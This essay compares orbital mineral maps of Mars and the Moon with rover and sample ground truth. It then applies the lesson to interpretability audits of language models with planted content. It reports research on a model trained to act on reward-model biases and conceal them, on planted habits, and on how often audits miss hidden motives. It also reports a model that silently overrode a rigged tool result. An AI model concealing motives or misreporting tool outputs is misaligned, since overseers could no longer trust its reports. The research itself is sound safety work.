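Opportunity's twin, Spirit, landed the same month in Gusev crater. A large channel runs into the crater, and water flowing through it should have formed a lake. When NASA chose the site, SpaceNews quoted one view: "There had to have been a lake in Gusev Crater at some point". This expectation came mainly from the shape of the land, and nobody had detected lake minerals on the crater floor.

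Spirit found basalt. The team drove it to a small crater called Bonneville, where the impact might have thrown up older rock from below, and found more basalt. Lava had evidently covered the plain after any lake dried up. The rover later found goethite, an iron mineral that needs water to form, in a range of hills that stood above the lava. The goethite is evidence of water at Gusev, but not of a lake on the crater floor. The basalt doesn't refute the lake, because lake deposits could still be underneath it.

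Predictions about the physical surface were much more accurate. *Assessment of Mars Exploration Rover Landing Site Predictions*, by Golombek, Arvidson and colleagues, compared orbital data with rover measurements at both sites. Thermal inertia measures how strongly the ground resists temperature changes (in J m⁻² s⁻⁰·⁵ K⁻¹). It is low for dust and high for solid rock.

| | Gusev, orbit | Gusev, rover | Meridiani, orbit | Meridiani, rover |
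|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albedo near the landing point | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Thermal inertia | 315 | 150–430 | 200 | 225 |
| Area covered by rocks | 8% ± 5% | About 4% | Between about 1% and 6% | Almost no loose rocks, some outcrop |

The thermal inertia at Meridiani corresponds to sand grains about 0.2 millimetres across, and Opportunity found fine sand everywhere. Golombek, Moore and colleagues (1999) report in *Assessment of Mars Pathfinder landing site predictions* that kilometre-scale data also correctly indicated a rocky plain laid down by floods at that earlier mission's landing site.

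Albedo and thermal inertia are properties of the present surface, and an orbiter measures them fairly directly. Identifying a former lake means inferring events from billions of years ago, and a later lava flow can bury the evidence without altering the channel that suggested a lake. Similarly, the first spectra of Ryugu from orbit indicated the right minerals but probably the wrong history.

### Clay at Gale

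Gale crater provides a more direct test of mineral maps. The orbital spectrometer CRISM had detected clay minerals in a band low on Mount Sharp, the mountain inside the crater. These clays were one reason NASA sent the rover Curiosity there in 2012. Curiosity carries a small X-ray diffractometer, CheMin, which identifies minerals in drilled powder by their crystal structure, as laboratories did with the Chang'e-5 soils.

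The rover drilled its first holes in a mudstone at Yellowknife Bay, on the crater floor, where orbital spectra had shown no clay. CheMin found that the rock was about 20% clay minerals by weight. In 2019 Curiosity reached the mapped clay band, where CheMin measured up to about 30%. Some of the mudstones the rover had drilled on the way held nearly as much, although they had no strong clay signal from orbit.

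The orbital detection was therefore correct, but the blank areas around it were misleading. Anyone who took them to mean that clay was absent would have concluded that the band differed sharply from the crater floor. The difference was much smaller, and the map partly reflected how well the clay was exposed.

CheMin data also showed that the proportions of two iron oxides, magnetite and hematite, vary between layers in the crater. *Multi-technique characterization of iron reduction by an Antarctic Shewanella* describes this variation as support for an ancient lake with a boundary between more and less oxidising water.

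### Why orbit and ground disagree

Pixel size explains many of the mismatches. According to SpaceNews' *Scientists think Mars has a bad case of rust*, TES could resolve areas about 3 kilometres across, and its successor THEMIS about 100 metres. Opportunity landed in Eagle crater, which is about 20 metres wide. Outcrop covers roughly 5% of the crater, or about 16 square metres, which is 0.16% of a THEMIS pixel and less than two millionths of a TES pixel. There is more outcrop in other craters and in cracks across the plain. But even inside Eagle crater, if the outcrop were one-third sulfate, sulfate would cover less than 2% of the ground.

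Orbital maps also average out variation within a pixel. Orbital data gave a single rock cover of 8% for the area where Spirit landed. Golombek and colleagues' fits to the larger rocks gave 5% at the landing point, 7% partway up the slope of Bonneville crater and 35% at its rim, all within a few hundred metres. The orbital figure was a reasonable average but far too low for the rim.

A second cause is dust, which covers much of Mars and can hide the rock completely. Suppose clay gives bare rock a band 5% deep, and thick dust covers nine-tenths of the surface. If the dust is about as bright as the rock, the combined spectrum has a band only 0.5% deep. Dust probably explains much of the missing clay signal at Yellowknife Bay. Mineral coatings can also hide the rock.

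Detection limits matter even on clean surfaces. In *Results from the Mars global surveyor thermal emission spectrometer*, Christensen, Anderson and colleagues could say from early TES data only that the dark areas they observed held less than 10% carbonate, 10% olivine, 20% clay and 5% quartz. A surface with 15% clay would fit that result. If a map leaves such areas blank without stating the detection limits, readers can mistake a mineral below its limit for one that is absent.

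Some materials also lack distinctive bands in the range an instrument covers. Hematite was a favourable case because its thermal infrared bands are strong and unlike those of basalt. Instruments on the ground also miss some materials. A Mössbauer spectrometer detects only minerals that contain iron, so it would miss the magnesium sulfate at Meridiani. X-ray diffraction identifies crystals but can't distinguish between the different kinds of glass and other disordered material in a powder, which make up a large part of many samples from Gale. A rover therefore usually needs several instruments, just as OSIRIS-REx needed two spectrometers.

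### Disagreement over the Moon's highlands

A few good samples are not always enough to correct a map. Researchers have samples from the Moon's bright highlands and still disagree about the region's average composition. The highlands consist largely of plagioclase, a pale mineral that probably floated to the top of an early ocean of magma. Researchers disagree about how much dark, iron- and magnesium-rich (mafic) material, mainly pyroxene and olivine, is mixed in with it.

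Warren and Korotev's *Ground truth constraints and remote sensing of lunar highland crust composition* compares several sources of data with results from the Spectral Profiler on Japan's Kaguya orbiter. For four soils from the Apollo 16 site, the Kaguya figures for mafic minerals are about 0.6 times those from other measurements. The ratio falls to about a third if the comparison uses only the crystals in the soil, or the minerals the soil would contain, given its chemistry, if it had fully crystallised. The ratio is also about a third at the Apollo 17 and Luna 20 sites and in the global medians.

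Warren and Korotev attribute much of the gap to reflected light sampling the soil unevenly. Impacts have turned part of the soil into glass, but the mineral bands come mostly from the part that is still crystalline. In highland soils the crystals are richer in plagioclase than the glass is, so the spectrum makes the whole soil look richer in plagioclase than it is. Grains of 10 to 20 micrometres also affect the spectrum far more than their small share of the mass would suggest, and they contain more glass than coarser grains.

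An orbital figure could therefore describe the crystals that produce the bands fairly well and still be wrong about the soil, and more so about the crust below. Warren and Korotev conclude that anyone using the Kaguya figures for the crust needs to nearly triple them first. A reading of 5% mafic minerals would become nearly 15%, which makes a large difference to theories of how the crust formed. Researchers can't use the samples to settle whether the map is accurate until they agree on which of these materials it describes.

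Warren and Korotev also doubt a report of several hundred places, each about 500 metres across, where the rock is at least 98% plagioclase. The places came from a search through millions of spectra, and random error makes the extremes of a large dataset look more extreme than they are. Suppose the rock were 90% plagioclase everywhere and measurements had a typical error of 2 percentage points. A reading of 98% would be four times the typical error above the true value. Readings at least that high would occur by chance about 32 times in a million, so a search through ten million measurements would produce about 320 false detections. The false minerals in CRISM images had a different cause, but they also became a problem because people were searching for rare pixels.

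### What a rover can't settle

Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed in 2021, shows how much disagreement can remain after a rover visits a site. Orbital estimates of carbonate there reach about 35%, according to *Experimental formation of carbonates from perchlorate and sulphate brines*, and carbonate near an ancient lake was one reason for choosing the site. A carbonate-rich band along the crater's inner edge, called the Margin unit, looked from orbit like a possible lakeshore.

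The rover confirmed the carbonate but found a more complicated history. Cowing (2026), in *Study Finds An Ancient History Of Water On Mars That Shifted*, reproduces a Purdue University account of work led by Candice Bedford. The higher rocks are rich in olivine and probably formed from magma that cooled slowly underground. Lower down, groundwater deposited carbonate in fractures, and other fluids later altered the rock. Bedford said that what rovers find on Mars seldom matches what scientists expect from orbit. Her comment was about geology, and physical predictions at Gusev and Meridiani have been much more accurate.

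Researchers still disagree about the lake's role. *Carbonated ultramafic igneous rocks in Jezero crater, Mars* (2026) concludes that the lake increased carbonate formation but was not its only cause. Jones, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stratigraphy of Carbonate-Bearing Rocks at the Margin of Jezero Crater, Mars*, favour the view that the eastern part of the unit formed at a shoreline, where waves reworked sediment from the older rocks beside it.

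The hardest case is Cheyava Falls, a mudstone in a valley that once fed the lake. It has dark nodules 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across and larger spots with dark rims and pale centres, all far too small for an orbiter to resolve. In *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025) examined the rock with several of the rover's instruments and found organic carbon.

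They identified the minerals in the spots mainly by their chemistry and colour. The rims have about three iron atoms for every two of phosphorus, which fits vivianite, an iron phosphate. The centres probably contain greigite, an iron sulfide with three iron atoms for every four of sulfur. The rover's X-ray instrument can detect diffraction only from crystals larger than about 40 to 60 micrometres, and the crystals in the spots are smaller. Several products of vivianite's oxidation also have the same ratio of iron to phosphorus, so the mineral identifications are provisional.

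On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals in cool, wet mud by using oxidised iron and sulfate to consume organic matter. Hurowitz and colleagues asked whether chemistry without life could do the same. It probably could for the iron, since many organic compounds can convert oxidised iron at 10 to 80 °C, although nobody knows whether the compounds in this rock are among them. The sulfide is harder to explain, because without life organic matter converts sulfate to sulfide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Sulfide could also have come from volcanic gases, but the rover had found no evidence of a source.

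This makes a biological origin worth taking seriously, but it is not the best-supported conclusion. The case against the non-living explanation depends partly on the rover not having found signs of heat or a source of sulfide, and the rover has explored only a small area. Hurowitz and colleagues call the features a "potential biosignature", meaning that they might be biological but researchers need more data before deciding. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in another of the rover's organic finds.

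Perseverance drilled a core, named Sapphire Canyon, from the rock. Laboratories on Earth could identify its minerals directly and measure its sulfur isotopes, since microbes that consume sulfate tend to favour the lighter ones. Hurowitz and colleagues expect such work to determine where the minerals and organic matter came from. That may be optimistic, because geologists have plenty of samples of Earth's ancient banded iron formations and, according to the *Shewanella* study, still can't exclude a non-biological origin for iron minerals in them.

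No mission is currently set to bring the core to Earth. NASA ended its earlier plan in 2025 because the cost had reached about $11 billion, and the samples might not have arrived until 2040. David (2026), in *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*, reports that a new team will start work in January 2027 and deliver its final report in the winter of 2027–2028. The team will only recommend a way to collect the samples, so a mission would still need approval and money. China plans to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return Martian samples in 2031, but it won't collect Perseverance's cores. Its samples could show what rock is like elsewhere on Mars without settling what made the spots at Cheyava Falls.

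### Which places get checked

Suppose a share q of a mineral map is wrong. The probability that n randomly chosen visits would all find it right is

P = (1 − q)ⁿ.

A map that was 60% wrong would still be right at all of three randomly chosen sites about 6% of the time (0.4³). A map that was 25% wrong would have about the same chance of being right at all of ten. Even a perfect record at ten random sites would therefore leave room for a lot of error, and the real landing sites are not random.

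Engineers exclude most of the planet before choosing a landing site. For Spirit and Opportunity, a site had to be near the equator, at low elevation, fairly flat, and neither too rocky nor too dusty. *Selecting landing sites for the 2003 Mars Exploration Rovers* (Squyres, Golombek and colleagues, 2004) describes how more than two years of study reduced about 155 candidates to four. Excluding dusty ground makes a landing safer, but it also removes the places where orbital mineral readings are least reliable. The map therefore tends to match ground measurements better at landing sites than it would elsewhere.

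Scientists then choose the most interesting of the safe sites, often ones with a strong mineral signal. Visiting these sites tests whether detections are real but reveals little about what the map has missed. If 100 areas contained clay and a map showed 20 of them, rovers sent only to those 20 would confirm every detection and never discover the other 80. Scientists learned about the unmapped clay at Gale because Curiosity drilled elsewhere before it reached its main target.

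Checking readouts from language models raises a similar problem. An auditor who investigates only the readouts that mention deception can find out how many are false alarms, but not how often the tool missed deception. It would help to check some readouts that don't mention it as well, provided the auditor had another way to find out what the model was doing.

A landing site can also happen to be unrepresentative of its surroundings. Spirit landed in the darkest part of its target area, where whirlwinds had removed much of the dust. The ground there was considerably less dusty than the orbital data implied for the rest of the area. If the team had treated the landing site as typical, they would have wrongly concluded that the orbital estimate of dust was too high.

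Selection is less of a problem when the map's next use resembles the cases already checked. Golombek and colleagues concluded that orbital data could be used to choose safe landing sites in future, which is reasonable because those sites would have to meet similar requirements. The argument is weaker for automated mineral mapping. In *Mineralogical Classification of CRISM Hyperspectral Data Under Uncertainty With Hybrid Neural Networks*, Platt, Arcucci and John trained a program to recognise 37 minerals that people had already identified in CRISM spectra. Its results at Jezero match the rover's observations, but Jezero has some of the clearest carbonate signals on Mars. Elsewhere, its agreement with human analysts mainly shows that it has learned to interpret spectra as they do, including any mistakes they share.

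## Testing interpretability tools on models with planted content

Interpretability researchers can test their tools on models and data sets whose content they already know, which serve as a substitute for the landing sites used to check planetary spectroscopy. The idea goes back to a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor whose design was completely known and learned little about how it worked.

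Researchers can plant anything from directions in artificial data to a motive in a working model. They know exactly what the artificial data contains, but it may not resemble data from a real model. When they train a motive into a model, they know what the training was meant to instil, but not how the model stores it.

### Artificial activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a language model altogether. They generate artificial activations by adding up known features:

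a = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero for most features at any one time) and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and about 34 features are active at once. To imitate real text, some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some occur only alongside a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

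Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 200 million of these activations. They treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembled, and scored it by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of its detections that are correct and the recall R is the share of true occurrences that it detects. The best type of SAE reached an average of about 0.88. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting came close to 1.

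Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes were trained with labels, so comparing them with SAEs isn't fair, but their score shows that a linear method can read the features almost perfectly. Poor SAE results on real models might be due to the models not storing concepts as directions, but this can't explain the results here because the features are directions by construction.

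The SAEs also had only 4,096 features to represent 16,384 true ones, which makes them more likely to blend several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they expect SAEs for real models to have the same shortage.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the true features. The matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained even more variance and recovered the features less well.

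Korznikov and colleagues had found much worse recovery in their own artificial data, but they scored recovery differently, and their data had many more active features per dimension. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, so it's hard to say which data set is more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in artificial data.

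### Decision rules in 720 models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted rules in a real but small language model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained 720 copies to answer yes or no to cases described by ten fields. Each copy's answers follow a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, price and horsepower. In another, a rule might lead to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

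An auditing agent receives ten cases with the studied model's answers, along with one tool's output for the same cases, and writes a hypothesis about the rule. A second language model applies that hypothesis to 90 new cases. The score is how often its predictions match the studied model's answers.

The design also tests whether the agent needed a tool at all. If a model explains itself truthfully when asked, an auditor can learn the rule without looking inside, and a tool may get credit for information that was available anyway. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give a true explanation, a third to give none, and a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields. They also prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

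√(I / 2),

where I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output adds about the answer to a new case, beyond the examples and the explanation. If the explanation already gives the rule, I is close to zero and even an excellent tool can't show a benefit.

The table gives the average accuracy on new cases. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens uses the model's final step to turn intermediate activations directly into words. Circuit tracing estimates how internal features influence one another and the answer.

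| Given to the agent besides ten examples | Models that don't explain | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
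| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they explained nothing or gave false explanations, relevance patching and gradients improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so most of the small differences in the lower rows mean little. Every method did poorly on rules with four fields, with accuracies between 57% and 61%.

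Relevance patching was better at identifying the fields than these accuracies suggest. For models that don't explain themselves, agents using it scored 78% on naming the right fields, compared with 62% for agents with no tool. The agents still had to work out the exact thresholds from ten examples, which is difficult however good the tool is.

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much importance each tool assigned to each field. With relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in these scores depended on whether the rule used the field. With the logit lens, only 2% depended on this, while 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly picked up what the prompt was about, which an auditor can find out by reading the prompt. Most of the tools didn't distinguish information that affects the decision from information that is merely present.

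The gains from looking inside the models also look modest next to the results of a simple program that had no access to their internals. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took the trees' majority vote. It was 77.1% accurate for models that don't explain themselves and 78.5% accurate for those that explain themselves falsely, where it was almost as good as relevance patching. However, the program had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model couldn't do.

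The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, produced broadly similar results on different tasks, such as arithmetic, whose intermediate steps researchers can specify. Attribution methods, which include gradients, were among the best at locating the parts of a model that matter for a task. SAE features were no better than the model's raw neurons at locating a particular variable. This agreement makes it less likely that Pando's results are specific to decision trees.

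### Patterns added while a model runs

Researchers can also plant content for the length of a single conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls this concept injection. To get a pattern for the word "bread", the researchers record the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for other words. They then add a multiple of the result, v, to the model's activations at one layer while it responds to something else:

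h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model that researchers might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. This tests the model's own report, not a separate tool.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection. (A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could easily produce no false alarms in 100 trials.)

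To check whether the injection just makes the model more likely to answer yes, the researchers injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes more often. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. But when the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection, so the 20% success rate depends on telling the model what to look for.

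The ground truth in this experiment is also incomplete, because the researchers know exactly which numbers they added but not everything those numbers represent in the model. When they injected the reverse of a concept's pattern, −v, Opus 4.1 detected it about as often as the original pattern and named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what the reverse of "bread" should mean, so nobody can mark these answers right or wrong. The model also embellished its correct reports, for instance by calling an injected pattern "overly intense", and the experiment provides no way to check such details.

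In a related experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason, so a self-report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

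### An audit with a planted cause

In the test closest to practical use, an agent must find out why a model misbehaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

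The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use tools before submitting a report. To succeed, it had to establish that the model had learned about documented biases in reward models, not just notice that chocolate kept turning up in recipes.

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to training data found the cause in 12% of runs, while agents with only conversation or SAE tools almost never did. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the descriptions. The agent needed only the general theme of the descriptions, which is the more reliable part. The Decoder puts their accuracy at about 64% for general topics but only 24% for specific quotations or numbers.

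The NLA helped agents connect a bias they had observed to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found. It also gave no benefit when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

The NLA may not have read the motive from the activations, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. That knowledge might partly explain why the NLA mentioned reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who only needs a lead may not care where it came from, but the source matters if the result is to count as evidence that NLAs read activations accurately. Running the same NLA on activations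 from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations.

The agents also benefited from knowledge that a real auditor might not have. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer often named individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. The success rate also depended on the marking scheme. The researchers added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals because the previous scheme had undervalued it. This change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

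### The same habit, trained in different ways

A tool's success with a planted behaviour may depend on how the behaviour was planted. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting each of three harmless habits in several ways: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained 61 models with these habits, based on two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters.

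They used seven training methods. Six add the habit after the model's ordinary training has finished, using example conversations, documents that contain the habit indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the habit to OLMo's original preference training. Less than 2.5% of the about 378,000 pairs are altered or added, so the model learns the habit along with its other behaviour.

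A strong habit is easier to detect than a weak one, however the model acquired it. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On average, the habits appeared in only 0.14% of replies to unrelated prompts.

The table shows one tool's results for the submarine habit in OLMo. The tool subtracts the model's activations before it acquired the habit from its activations afterward, and uses the logit lens to turn the difference into words. The score is the total probability of the habit-related words among the 100 most probable words.

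| Training method | Military replies that mention submarines | Score at the last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| DPO afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| DPO afterwards, habit only | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Conversations afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Conversations afterwards, habit only | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

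The models behave almost alike, but their scores at the last layer differ by a factor of 20. The model trained only on conversations that show the habit scores highest at the last layer and lowest at the layer before it. A researcher who tested the tool on that model alone could have concluded that the tool works very well or hardly at all, depending on the layer.

Activation oracles varied widely too. On average, they led an investigator to the right habit 41% of the time in the 61 trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the replies of one that already has the habit. The average fell to 16% in these models, although the habit was about as strong, and was under 6% in those whose teacher had learned the habit through DPO. This may be because training data written to instil a habit has an unnatural style, which leaves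 its own trace. A distilled model wouldn't pick up that trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary replies.

Integrated DPO usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and with steering, a method that exaggerates the difference between two models' activations and examines the resulting text. The results otherwise showed little pattern. Earlier work had found that adding unrelated data reliably makes a planted habit harder to detect, but in eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, it made the habit harder to detect in two, made it easier in two, and made no difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed between habits and between base models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain these inconsistencies, but the researchers checked this only for the cake habit.

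Most of the best results also required comparison with the earlier model. Without it, the highest score in the table falls from 0.687 to 0.000012. Developers often keep earlier versions of their models, but an earlier version may already have the behaviour they are looking for.

The models were small and their habits harmless, and two models matched for how often they show a habit may still differ in other ways. Larger models might give more consistent results. The experiment does show that models can behave alike without being equally legible, which makes a result from a single model organism hard to interpret.

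### Choosing a stand-in

The OSIRIS-REx team had a similar problem with its stand-ins for Bennu. In its blind test, the analysts successfully identified organic matter in the mixtures but did not do as well with the meteorites, where the ingredients are arranged differently. Even if a test rock contains the same share of an ingredient as the real one, or a test model shows a habit as often as the real one, an instrument may not detect it equally well in both.

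A plausible argument that a stand-in resembles the real thing can be wrong. Integrated DPO is attractive because an unwanted behaviour might well arise in a similar way, during a model's ordinary training. Spectroscopists had a comparable reason to prefer powders as references for asteroids, and they learned that solid pieces were a better match in the thermal infrared only because they had samples from Bennu.

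Planetary scientists also had meteorites, natural objects whose composition laboratories can establish independently. Interpretability researchers have few natural examples of hidden behaviour that they have confirmed independently, so they can't yet say whether a fine-tuned, integrated or distilled model is the best stand-in for the models they are worried about.

Without that knowledge, it makes sense to use a varied set of stand-ins, as the OSIRIS-REx team did, and report the spread of results. Szablewski and colleagues recommend building benchmarks with models made in many different ways, matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour, and not treating any one model's result as meaningful by itself.

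### What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark score applies most directly to the kind of content planted, the way it was planted, the models tested, and the alternative used for comparison. Pando supports the claim that relevance patching helps an agent predict yes-or-no decisions in small models that don't explain themselves truthfully. It is much weaker evidence that relevance patching would reveal a large model's hidden aims.

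*SynthSAEBench* and *Pando* argue that failures are informative even in an artificial test, because a tool that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This argument is convincing for *SynthSAEBench*, where the assumptions behind SAEs hold exactly. It is less certain for model organisms, because some are much harder to read than others, and a distilled one might be harder than a natural case. A tool's score on model organisms could therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on ordinary models.

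A low detection rate also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit finds such a motive 12% of the time when it exists and never reports one that doesn't. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive is

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5) = 0.47,

so the auditor has learned very little. Ten independent audits that all found nothing would lower it to 22%. Repeated audits with the same tool are unlikely to be independent, though, because an NLA trained on the wrong layer could miss the motive every time. A blank readout, like a blank area on a mineral map, is weak evidence of absence.

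A positive result would be far more informative, but only if false alarms are rare. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires models with nothing planted in them. The concept injection experiments included trials with nothing planted. The NLA audit's only target contained the motive, so the audit provides a detection rate but no false-alarm rate.

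## Checking readouts when the right answer is unknown

An ordinary model has no planted answer for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to find, but researchers can still check the NLA's claims about the input text and some of its claims about the model. They can sometimes check a claim about how the model came to behave as it does against its training data. They can test a claim about what the model is doing, or why, by changing something and running the model again to see whether it behaves as the claim implies. They have no record to compare with a claim about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give examples of all four kinds of claim, mostly from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

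### Themes and details

Confabulation was measured by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the checkable claims in the NLA's output and compared each with the text. Claims about the general theme, such as that a passage concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Most false claims were related to the passage, but some were not. For example, the NLA's output wrongly stated that a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

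Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente's team released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. In one example from a Qwen model, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three other names. Yet a judge given only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

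When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier descriptions. The repeated claims don't confirm each other independently, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer describes them all. Checking for repetition can expose random inventions but not systematic errors, which would also repeat.

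### A hypothesis about training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but that doesn't seem to explain the Russian reply. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

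The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Because there was no plausible cue for this, the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. Such examples could train a model to look for faint traces of another language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

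This is the closest parallel in interpretability to a prediction confirmed by a returned sample. The hypothesis was specific, the training data existed independently of the NLA, and the search could have found nothing. However, the data support a hypothesis that people formed after reading the descriptions, not necessarily the descriptions themselves. Faulty examples could have taught the model to switch languages on faint cues without the model representing anything about who the user was. Finding the data also doesn't prove that they caused the switching. Testing that would require retraining the model without them.

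It is also hard to tell how often such leads succeed. The OSIRIS-REx team published its expectations before the capsule landed, so anyone could see that it had missed the phosphate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a second odd behaviour that they traced to training data using the NLA, but researchers are more likely to write up leads that worked than leads that didn't. Auditors could fix this by recording every hypothesis a readout prompts before looking for evidence, then reporting how many turn out to be right.

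### Testing claims about causes

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active throughout the original problem. The model's answer drew on both its own early result and the tool's, but more on its own. This is good evidence for the NLA's account of where 491 came from.

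The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph concerns the source of the digits, so it provides little evidence either way. Šekrst and Geld consider an explanation faithful only if the internal state it describes does what the explanation claims. By that standard, a check can support one part of a description and leave the rest untested.

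Another way to test a description is to edit it. When Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA's output at the end of that line suggests that the model already plans to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse and passed both versions through the reconstructor (AR). They then added the difference to the model's activation h:

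h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original),

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were garbled.

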